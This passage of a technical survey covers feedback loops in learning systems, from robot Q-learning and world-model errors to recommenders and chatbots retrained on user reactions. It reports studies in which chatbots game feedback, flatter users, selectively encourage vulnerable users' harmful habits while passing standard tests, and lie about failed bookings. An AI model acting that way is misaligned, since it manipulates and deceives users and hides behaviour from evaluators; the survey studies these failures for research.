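A common response in robotics is domain randomisation, which varies simulator properties such as friction, mass and lighting between rollouts. Suppose a simulated gripper can hold a cup by a trick that works only when friction is between 0.78 and 0.82. If friction is fixed at 0.8, the trick always succeeds and an ordinary grasp succeeds 90% of the time, so training favours the trick. If the simulator instead draws friction uniformly between 0.4 and 1.2, the trick works in 5% of rollouts, while an ordinary grasp that tolerates the whole range still works in 90%, so training favours the ordinary grasp.

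Domain randomisation has a similar purpose to raising the temperature in Doom, and similar limits. Very wide parameter ranges can make the task too hard to learn, and narrow ones may leave out the real value. Randomisation also cannot remove an error that every version of the simulator shares. For example, varying the friction would not have stopped the box surfing as long as agents could push themselves through the air.

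### Success in the model and on the robot

World models for robots now predict camera video, and several teams use them to train vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *WoVR* (2026) warns that hallucination, its term for a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes, can produce false signals of success. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that a policy may learn to exploit a world model's errors instead of learning actions that work.

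*DreamTrue* (2026) measured such false successes by replaying the actions of four policies in several world models. The tasks were for two-armed robots in a conventional simulator, which supplied the correct outcomes. For the comparison models, the line of best fit was

predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087.

A policy with a true success rate of 10% would therefore appear to succeed about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would appear to succeed about 91% of the time. The excess came mostly from failed grasps that the models showed as completed. DreamTrue's own world model removed most of this bias, and its average error in success rates was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9.

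*WoVR+* (2026) compared success rates in a learned model with those on a real robot. It tested two policies on three tasks, with 120 rollouts on the robot and 120 in the model for each combination. Each rollout in the model began from the first images of a real one. Across the six combinations, the real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.97. This is encouraging for comparing policies without running them on a robot, but six points are few, and a model that overrated every policy by the same amount could have the same correlation.

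The test also preceded any reinforcement learning inside the model. Robometer's overall accuracy looked good before training too. Detecting exploitation would require repeating the comparison with policies trained on the model's predictions.

Some evidence suggests that such training can help. *WoVR* reports higher success rates on several real robots after reinforcement learning in its world model, with measures to limit the effect of hallucinations. *WoVR+* also trained a policy to imitate successful imagined rollouts. Success rose from 71% to 91% for attempts from fixed starting positions, but only from 72.7% to 76.6% for attempts from random ones.

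## Robot grasping and value functions that supply their own training targets

A policy that trains inside a world model can exploit the model's false predictions until someone runs it in the real environment. A value function, which predicts how much reward an action will eventually bring, can similarly overestimate the actions the policy chooses. But when a robot acts on such a prediction in the real world, it records the actual result, and further training can use that result to correct the prediction, so the policy's effect on its own training data can be helpful here.

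### Targets that move as the network learns

A robot arm earns a reward of 1 if it is holding an object at the end of an attempt, and 0 otherwise. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward after the arm takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. If these values are accurate, the arm needs no separate policy, because it can take the action with the highest value.

Q-learning estimates these values from stored steps, each made up of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. It adjusts a network so that Q(s, a) moves towards the target

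r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The training target adds the reward from the environment to the network's own discounted estimate of the value of the best next action, a method known as bootstrapping. Suppose an attempt consists of reaching, closing the gripper and lifting, with a reward of 1 for lifting, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and every estimate starting at 0. The first round of fitting raises the value of lifting to 1. The target for closing the gripper then becomes 0.9, and a round later the target for reaching becomes 0.81.

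When a value function supplies its own training targets, each change to the network also changes the targets, unlike the fixed labels in an image collection. DQN, a form of Q-learning that became known for playing Atari games, slows these changes by computing the targets from an older copy of the network. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that DQN replaces this copy only at fixed intervals. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore describes DQN as a sequence of supervised regression problems.

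### Why the maximum comes out too high

Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54 because it belongs to the action with the most positive error.

The overestimate then passes to earlier states. If ten actions in the previous state all lead to this one and earn no reward, their targets average 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.39, when they should be 0. If the network adds fresh errors of the same size there, the highest estimate in the previous state averages about 2.9. One step further back it averages 4.2, and along a very long chain it approaches 15.4.

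Errors in a real network are not independent, so these figures are only an illustration. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports substantial overestimation by DQN in some Atari games. The paper's remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value. If the two networks' errors were independent, the chosen action's value in the example would average 0. In practice one network is an older copy of the other, and *Deep Double Q-learning* notes that Double DQN removes only part of the bias.

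### What an agent learns by acting on a mistake

Suppose the agent now acts on its ten estimates, and each action ends the attempt with a reward of 0. The agent tries the action with the highest estimate, lowers that estimate to 0, and then tries the next highest. About half the estimates start out positive, so after five tries on average, none is positive and the maximum is 0, which is correct. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback.

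Underestimates need a different treatment because an agent that always follows its estimates never tries the best action if that action's estimate is too low. Most algorithms therefore also take some actions at random.

Training on a fixed log of data never tests the overestimated action. Suppose the log contains three of the ten actions often enough for their estimates to be exact. The highest of the other seven estimates averages about 1.35, so the policy chooses an action that isn't in the log, and more training on the same log doesn't correct the estimate.

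The reward and the environment stay the same while training refits the value function and the agent's choices change which actions appear in the data. Practice makes the value function better at predicting the stated reward, but it does not correct a reward that is wrong. In CoastRunners, for example, each lap would have added evidence that circling earned more points than racing.

### Two learners, one stream of data

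In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) tested learning from logged data on a simulated hopping robot. One log held another agent's entire million-step training run, with large random variations in its actions. Another held a million steps by an expert. With either log, the learner did much worse than the agent that collected the data. Given the expert's log, it soon switched to actions the expert would not have taken, because its network assigned them unrealistically high values.

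Fujimoto and colleagues also trained two agents side by side, with the same algorithm on the same stored steps. One agent chose all the actions, while the other only learned from the results. The passive agent did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable.

They attribute these failures to extrapolation error, which is wrong value estimates for state-action pairs missing from the log. To reduce this error, they let the learner choose only actions similar to the logged ones. They prove that in finite, deterministic environments, this version of Q-learning does at least as well as the policy that collected the log, starting from any state in the log.

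Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the side-by-side experiment in more detail and named it tandem learning. It resembles a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled their movement developed adequate sight. Ostrovski and colleagues paired Double DQN agents on 57 Atari games. The two networks in each pair had the same design and trained on the same batches in the same order, differing only in their random starting values. The passive agents generally failed to learn to play well. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

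Overestimation explained only part of the passive agent's failure. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training. When the researchers gave the passive agent the same targets as the active one, the overestimation disappeared, but the agent still failed in all except the easiest games.

In another experiment, they trained an agent to play well, made a copy, and froze the original. The copy then kept training on data from the original's continued play. Although the copy started out playing the same way as the expert that generated its data, its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. This happened even when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns the frozen agent had received. The copy's values remained accurate for the actions the frozen agent usually took, but it had few examples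 of other actions, and slightly overestimating one of those is enough to change what the copy does.

The gap narrowed substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. This test covered only a few games, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks. A large and varied log also helps. Ostrovski and colleagues cite strong results by Agarwal and colleagues, who trained agents on all 200 million steps of earlier training runs, whereas the passive agents in the Ostrovski study drew on the latest million. Ostrovski and colleagues still conjecture that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed data, which goes well beyond what they tested.

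### When practice fails to correct

Trying an action corrects its estimated value only if the training target is accurate. In the ten-action example, the target was just the reward, but for an early action in a long task, the target is mostly the network's own estimate of future reward.

A gripper can hold a soft toy in many different positions, each of them rare. Suppose the network estimates the value of lifting from one of these positions at 0.9, but the true value is 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.9, each stored step that led to this position then moves the estimated value of closing the gripper towards 0.81 instead of 0.27. More examples of closing the gripper don't help until the arm has lifted the toy from that position often enough to correct the estimate for lifting.

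Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tree of seven states. Every run starts at the root, turns left or right twice, and receives a reward at one of the four end states. With random turns, the root appears in every run and each end state in only a quarter of them. The network shares parameters between states, so updating one value can make another wrong that was already correct. In this example, Q-learning on the agent's own data never converges, but the values converge within a few rounds when the updates start with the end states and work back to the root.

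They also prove that, for trees of depth H, the number of rounds Q-learning needs on such data can grow at least in proportion to γ^(−H), if it converges at all. This holds even if the data include every possible step and the estimator can represent the correct values almost perfectly. The growth is exponential but can be slow. With γ = 0.9, the bound doubles about every 6.6 levels, while the number of states doubles with every level.

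In experiments on small environments, Kumar and colleagues trained on every possible step and varied only the weight of each one. When they weighted steps by how often the current policy visited them, the learned values sometimes ended up far from the correct ones. Mixing in data from earlier policies made this less common, but learning could still become unstable, even when the policy was nearly optimal. In one run, the error tended to grow in the states the policy visited most.

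Their method, DisCor, gives more weight to stored steps whose targets are probably accurate. They report a final success rate 50% higher than a standard algorithm's on a set of robotic manipulation tasks. The tandem results are compatible with theirs, because although the passive agent performed as well as the active one when half its training data was its own, the active agent may not have reached the best possible policy.

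### Grasping from logs and from practice

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) applied Q-learning to seven real robot arms that picked objects out of bins. Each arm used images from a camera over its shoulder and had up to 20 steps to grasp something. The software checked for success by comparing images of the bin before and after the arm dropped whatever it was holding.

Over four months, the arms made 580,000 grasp attempts. A simple hand-written program controlled them at first and succeeded 15% to 30% of the time. Once a learned policy reached a 50% success rate, it took over the data collection. The researchers trained a new network on only the data from these attempts, then continued training it while the arms practised with the current policy. They raised the share of new data in training from 1% to 50% over the first million updates.

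| Training data | Success on unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|
| 320,000 logged grasps | 78% |
| 580,000 logged grasps | 87% |
| 580,000 logged grasps and 28,000 by the current policy | 96% |

Success rose by nine percentage points with the last 260,000 logged grasps and by another nine with the 28,000 new ones. The final test of each policy covered 714 attempts, so the second gain meant that failures fell from about 93 to 28, far more than chance would explain. Success also rose from 81% to 95% in a version where a hand-written rule decided when an attempt was over.

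Kalashnikov and colleagues think the new grasps probably worked as "hard negative mining", meaning that they supplied failures in situations where the network had predicted success. The comparison does not isolate this effect, because the network also trained for longer on more data, and no run added 28,000 grasps by an older policy instead. The log already contained grasps by earlier versions of the learned policy, so it included some corrections of their mistakes.

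Other results from the same project fit the explanation. To reduce overestimation, the researchers estimated the next action's value with two older copies of the network and used the lower estimate. When the network learned from the log alone, this raised success from 63% to 81%. In simulation, where the arms practised throughout, the same change made only a small difference, as one would expect if practice was already correcting many of the overestimates.

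The variety of the logged data also mattered. In simulation, training on 300,000 steps from the hand-written program produced a policy with a 20% success rate, and training on 300,000 steps from a mediocre learned policy produced one with a 37% success rate. Combining half of each dataset raised the success rate to 86%, although both sources had succeeded in only about 30% of their own attempts. The hand-written program nearly always moved the gripper down and then up, so its data contained few examples of other movements.

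### Robot policies that start from logs and then practise

Current methods for learning from logs are designed to prevent overestimation before the robot acts. According to *ROVE* (2026), some of them penalise high values, while others avoid estimating values for actions that are not in the log. *Learning While Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its target uses a high percentile of the estimated values of recorded actions instead of the maximum over all actions, and a lower percentile where the estimates are more uncertain. In the ten-action example, the 70th percentile would average about 0.38, compared with 1.54 for the maximum.

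Such caution can cause trouble when practice begins. Wang and colleagues warn that values learned from logs can become too pessimistic to guide further learning, and *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) notes that performance usually drops sharply at first because the training data shifts. *GUARD* (2026) points to the same shift when a value function steers a robot hand. The hand's actions then no longer match the data the function was fitted to, so the function has to keep learning from new attempts.

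Wang and colleagues use the same training objective for logs and practice to make the switch between them less abrupt. They also keep the policy close to a fixed imitation policy by using the exponential formula for training with a KL penalty, replacing the reward with Q. They trained one policy for 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and brewing tea. After learning from logs, the robots practised for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of new data.

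In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy for each of eight tasks, such as folding towels and pouring, and limited how far each update could change the policy. They show the progress of training for the bowling task, where success did not drop when practice began.

| | Imitation only | After training on stored data | After online practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, average success on eight tasks | 67.8% | 91.8% | 100% |
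| Wang and colleagues, average score on four long tasks | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Wang and colleagues give half credit for a step completed with a small flaw or on a second try. The final average score across their eight tasks was 0.95.

The results in Lei and colleagues' middle column already include practice. Their policy made a batch of attempts, trained on everything stored so far, and then made another batch, so training on its own results was correcting its behavior well before the last stage. The final policies succeeded in all 450 test attempts. However, most tasks had only 50 attempts, and a policy that fails 5% of the time would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of completing 50 attempts without a failure.

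In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people took over when a robot needed help, and the policy also learned from their corrections. Some of the gain from 0.79 to 0.91 may come from people demonstrating what to do in situations the robot had reached, as in DAgger. Such corrections were not enough by themselves, since a version of DAgger with the same four hours of practice scored only 0.73. But that version started from the imitation policy, without the training on logged failures that had already brought the other policy to 0.79.

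## Learners that change the users they learn from

The users of a recommender, a program that chooses which articles or videos to show them, can react to its choices by developing new interests or by leaving. A soft toy, by contrast, does not become easier for a robot to grasp because the robot's value function assigns it a high value.

The news recommender in the Background section was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Suppose half of its readers follow only sport, and it predicts their clicks correctly 90% of the time. The other half read a bit of everything, and it predicts their clicks correctly 50% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%. Better predictions for the second group would raise this figure. But accuracy would also reach 90% if the second group left the site, or if seeing mostly sports news made them read like sports fans. In either case, the scoring formula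 would stay the same, but the readers would have changed in response to the recommender.

Krueger and colleagues treat some readers leaving as covariate shift, the same kind of change that affected the braking car. A change in what a given reader clicks is concept shift, in which the right prediction for the same input changes.

### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner would learn to behave that way more often than chance with enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

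On the news site, there is an incentive to drive away the mixed readers because their clicks are harder to predict. This incentive may still be hidden from a recommender that adjusts only to its error on the current click, because that error is the same whether or not the reader comes back. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not pursue it, for example if it can't learn which articles make people leave.

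A myopic learner counts only immediate reward, which means its discount factor γ is 0. Changing the users increases its reward only on later visits, so training should give it no credit for doing so. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this still holds when engineers put a myopic learner inside a larger training procedure.

The experiments mostly used population-based training, which engineers normally use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it ranks them by performance, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly varies all the learners' settings. Each learner's ordinary training is the inner loop, and the ranking and copying form the outer loop.

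### A worse guess that makes the next one easier

In the prediction test, the learner receives no input and has to predict two random numbers at each step. One, here called the lever, always has mean 0 and variance 1. The other, the payoff number, also has mean 0, but its variance is either σ² or zero. If the learner predicts a value above 0.5 for the lever, the payoff number has zero variance at the next step, so predicting 0 for it will be exactly right.

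The score is the squared error, and the best prediction for both numbers at any single step is 0. Predicting just over 0.5 for the lever adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and removes σ² from the error on the payoff number at the next step. Over many steps, this lowers the total expected error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. A myopic learner should still predict 0, and it fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5 for the lever.

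### A game against one's past self

In the other test, the agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The agent can't observe that action, but its reward depends on it.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | 0.5 | 0 |

At any step, defecting always earns the agent 0.5 more than cooperating, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward, whatever the agent does then. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation counts as failure here because it means that a supposedly myopic agent has learned to give up immediate reward to improve its future circumstances.

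Without an outer loop, learners trained by ordinary gradient methods almost never failed either test. They often failed with population-based training, especially when the population was large and copying was frequent. Both conditions used the same scoring formulas and an inner loop that did not account for future effects.

### Two ways around a short horizon

An outer loop can restore the incentive to pursue future reward by evaluating learners over a longer period. Over one step, constant defection earns 0.5 more than constant cooperation. Over two steps they earn the same, and over ten steps cooperation earns 4 more. Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the last T steps. The agents then cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

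This cannot be the whole explanation, because population-based training also produced cooperation when it ranked the agents after every step. The other mechanism is that an agent's past and present actions are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so its current reward already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

In an example adapted from the paper, five agents start out always cooperating and earn 0. One agent switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the outer loop, which uses only the latest reward, copies it onto another. The new defector also earns 0.5 at first, but the original now earns −0.5. One step later, both defectors earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts to overwrite the defectors with cooperators. Within a few more steps, all five agents are cooperating again.

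The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning with γ = 0, so the agents in effect kept an average of the rewards that followed each action. They acted at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher average. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agents would defect. But in three of the five runs in the main experiment, the agents kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

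In such runs, both averages stayed near −0.07. Cooperating earns 0 after cooperation and −1 after defection, so an average of −0.07 means that 7% of the agent's cooperative actions followed a defection. By the same reasoning, about 43% of its defections followed cooperation. Over a long run, switches in the two directions must be about equally common, so the agent must cooperate about 86% of the time. Whenever a few lucky defections raise the average for defecting, the agent defects repeatedly and earns −0.5 each time, which soon lowers that average again.

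This failure occurred in ten of 30 runs, a lower rate than the three in five seen in a subset of those runs. It also required the previous action to be set to cooperation at the start and the agent to begin with an invented memory of a defection that had earned −0.5. Without that kind of start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is a poor guide to how often non-myopic behaviour occurs in practice.

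### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy that rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates still gives up 0.5 in reward, but another agent moves into its environment at the next step and collects the extra 1. Cooperation then raises the other agent's ranking, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the cooperator.

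Rotation brought failures close to the level of ordinary training in both tests and stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. The main exception was a small population of ten agents with copying after every step, where cooperation still reached as much as 20%.

### A simulated news site

To test whether these failures also occur in something closer to a real service, the researchers simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. The recommender chooses the top article using a small neural network that learns to predict these clicks.

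Each type of reader has a loyalty score g, and the probability that the next visitor is of that type is proportional to e^g. After a visit, the type's loyalty changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article, and its interest in that kind of article rises slightly. These rules can quickly concentrate the readership. If a type's interest in the articles it sees stays at 0.9, 100 visits add 2.7 to its loyalty, which multiplies its frequency relative to a type with unchanged loyalty by about 15.

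Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without it, using matching random seeds. Each trial had 20 recommenders. In the trials with population-based training, an outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster and further in these trials than in the others. The mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall.

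More accurate recommenders might cause more change just by matching articles to readers better, so the researchers also compared the two training methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less change than ordinary training when accuracy was below about 60%, and with more change above that. They interpret this as a sign that only fairly capable recommenders can take advantage of the incentive.

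Rotation did not solve the problem here. It had little effect on the amount of change when combined with population-based training, and mainly slowed learning without it. Every copy of the game has the same rules and rewards the same behaviour, but the copies of the news site become different as their readers change. A recommender that has learned to predict one readership may therefore be moved to another that needs different predictions. A real service would also have difficulty finding separate groups of users who don't influence each other.

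### How much was built in

The simulated readers are programmed to grow fonder of whatever the recommender shows them. Even without an outer loop, the readership usually narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps. The experiment therefore can't establish that real recommenders change people, or by how much. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift occurs by construction, and that they were testing whether changing the learning algorithm increases it.

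The objection does not undermine that comparison, because the same rules applied to both groups of recommenders. But the size of the difference depends on those rules. The main results held only when the readers began in roughly equal numbers and the readership changed faster than individual readers' interests did.

Some independent evidence supports the assumed effects. The researchers cite experiments in which seeing a false news story once made people more likely to believe it later. But their simulation also relies on the assumption that believing a story makes people want more like it, which findings about belief alone don't establish.

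The incentive also matters only if a system keeps learning from people it has already influenced. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an earlier workshop version of the research by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, linked the problem to online training, in which the learner continues to train while in use. Companies now repeatedly retrain chatbots on their users' reactions, which is a more realistic setting for the problem.

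### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot to attract heart emojis, which users add to about 0.1% of its messages. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to a baseline model or to one of two models that gave the heart score more weight, with at least a million prompts per group.

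| Weight on the heart score | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.72% | |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The increases are roughly 100 and 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 19%. The interval may be too narrow, because its calculation assumes that prompts are independent, although one person can send many.

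The farewells are a clear case of specification gaming. People often add a heart when they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The retrained models ended conversations themselves and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations, the model with the highest weight said goodbye turn after turn. Training had made goodbyes, which people tend to react to, more common without changing anyone's tastes.

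Random assignment makes it likely that the models caused the difference in hearts, but it does not show how. Users may have preferred a warmer tone without having changed themselves. Consistent with this, the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where hearts were already common. Han and colleagues do not report whether users' expectations or habits changed.

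Their training also gave the chatbot little reason to change users, because the reward scored one reply at a time. Longer-term effects could still matter if they influenced which model was released. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, refined with data that came to include large amounts of user traffic. In seven-day comparisons with a baseline, seven of the eight publicly deployed generations increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth.

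If a company keeps whichever version does best over a week and trains the next one from it, the company acts as an outer loop with a one-week horizon. Krueger and colleagues did not study this kind of selection, but their results suggest that it would be weak here, because failures were most common with large populations and frequent copying, and eight releases offer few chances for selection.

Nie and colleagues also limited how much their users' behavior could shape the training data. No single character could supply more than 3% of the training conversations, and they adjusted the sample to match either the original traffic or chosen targets. Most of the reward came from trained annotators because signals from users were noisy. These measures make it harder for popularity to reinforce itself, although the annotators still judged conversations that earlier versions had helped to shape.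 Weekly tests could also miss slow changes in users that affect both groups.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (a tendency to please and agree with the user) in check. A small group of users had liked the new model in testing, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

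OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. Such a short episode offers little evidence about lasting changes in users, and because several changes went out together, it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. The origin of sycophancy is also disputed more generally. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes that one study found it in models before any training on human preferences, while a later check on OpenAI's models did not reproduce the finding. (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also cites a formal argument that optimising a learned reward can amplify a bias towards agreement in the preference data.)

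### Finding susceptible users or creating them

A model can raise its approval by changing users, or by identifying which users will approve of bad behaviour and treating them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this on a chatbot whose users were simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers retrained the chatbot, using the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

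In one setting, simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or drug use. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful habit. Even when these "gameable" users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while still giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because the tests rarely included the cues that triggered the behaviour.

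The chatbot could also learn to target gameable users from cues that did not describe their vulnerability. In one version, with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the only visible difference was a favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage users who liked red. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only as the conversation continued. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

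These chatbots found users who were already susceptible. The researchers fixed each user's type and the share of each type in advance, so the chatbots could not enlarge the susceptible group. Training changed only the policy, not how the simulated users rated replies.

In another setting, a simulated user asked the chatbot whether to try something risky, such as online gambling, and the answer could influence whether the user did it. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The training score averaged the ratings from both turns, so the chatbot could raise its score by persuading the user in the first turn. It learned to leave out the drawbacks and greatly increased the share of users who took the risk.

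This is the closest of these experiments to the incentive that Krueger and colleagues described, but the researchers again built the effect into the setup. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to lead so reliably to better ratings. The change also concerned one action within one conversation, not a lasting preference. When they extended the horizon to up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They expect, but have not shown, that better algorithms will make longer horizons more dangerous.

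The behaviour was hard to prevent even in these simple settings. Harmful behaviour persisted in the therapy setting even when as much as 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful often helped, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. For example, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings instead learned to talk users out of booking.

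It is hard to tell from records of user behaviour whether real users have changed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that a recommender can bias its own data even if preferences stay fixed. Suppose a reader clicks 60% of the sports stories and 50% of the political stories she sees. If the site shows her equal numbers of both, sport accounts for 55% of her clicks. If it shows her nine sports stories for every political one, the figure rises to 92%. She appears to have lost interest in politics, although her tastes haven't changed.

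A direct test would give two randomly chosen groups different models for several months, then switch both groups to the same model. A difference that persisted after the switch would be evidence that the users themselves had changed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to anticipate such changes before deployment. The method trains a model on past interactions to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender, and compares the prediction with how they would have developed without a recommender. The demonstration used simulated users, and nobody can observe how a real person's preferences would have developed without a recommender.

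A chatbot may also change which users it learns from. An analysis of online discussions, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), describes some people who noticed flattery, stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. If many people did this, the remaining conversations would come increasingly from users who like flattery, and their ratings would count for more in the next round of training. The study does not measure whether this has happened.

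After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help, because a person may later regret advice that felt good at the time. But it also lengthens the reward horizon, so a model would be rewarded for making its users easier to satisfy.

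## Retraining in an environment that responds to the policy

When a company retrains a chatbot on its users' reactions, the data comes from people whom an earlier version has already influenced. Each retraining may change those people again, so the policy might never settle, and if it does, it might not be a good one.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy affects which states occur, but the environment's reward function and transition probabilities stay fixed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) drops this assumption and lets both depend on the deployed policy π, writing them as r_π and P_π. Its examples are recommenders that change who uses them and how, and self-driving cars that change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. The framework also fits a reward model that engineers keep retraining on the policy's latest behaviour.

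### Stable and optimal policies

Let V(π; π′) be the expected return of policy π in the environment that π′ has produced. A policy π is performatively stable if

V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every policy π′.

Engineers who retrain in the environment that a stable policy has produced find nothing better. A policy π is performatively optimal if

V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π′) for every policy π′.

Here each alternative is judged in the environment that it would produce itself.

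Suppose a navigation app sends a share p of all drivers down road A and the rest down road B. Each driver on road A gets a reward of 1 − p, because the road slows as it fills, and each driver on road B always gets 0.4. The average reward per driver is p(1 − p) + 0.4(1 − p).

| Share on road A | Road A pays | Road B pays | Average per driver | Best choice at these payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | All on A |
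| 30% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.49 | All on A |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | Any split |
| 100% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.00 | All on B |

If the engineers retrain the app after each change in traffic, it alternates between sending everyone down road A and everyone down road B, and drivers get an average reward of 0.20. The split is stable when 60% of drivers take A, because both roads then give the same reward. The average reward is highest when 30% take A, but retraining would immediately move drivers away from that split, because A's reward is then 0.7, which is higher than B's. Retraining holds that 0.7 fixed and leaves out how much each extra driver slows the others.

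Mandal and colleagues give a similar example with one state and two actions, in which the optimal policy earns at most about 6% more than the stable one. The gap depends on how strongly the environment responds. They prove that regularised retraining, described below, can come arbitrarily close to the optimal return as the environment's response approaches zero.

### Why a penalty makes retraining settle

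The idea of a stable policy comes from performative prediction, which studies the same problem for models that only make predictions. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank whose credit model influences what applicants report about themselves. They also recall a case with no stable model. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

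To rule out such jumps, Mandal and colleagues assume that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in the environment. With d for the policy's occupancy, or how often it visits each state and takes each action there, they require

‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r · ‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p · ‖d − d′‖,

where ε_r and ε_p measure how sensitive the rewards and transitions are. This guarantees that a stable occupancy exists, but retraining may still jump back and forth over it, as the navigation app does. They therefore subtract a penalty, (λ/2) · ‖d‖², from the return at each retraining. The penalty is smallest when the policy spreads its visits evenly, so it discourages all-or-nothing choices.

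In the routing example, the retrained share p′ maximises

p′(1 − p) + 0.4(1 − p′) − (λ/2)(p′² + (1 − p′)²),

where p is the current share. Setting the slope to zero gives

p′ = 1/2 + (0.6 − p)/(2λ),

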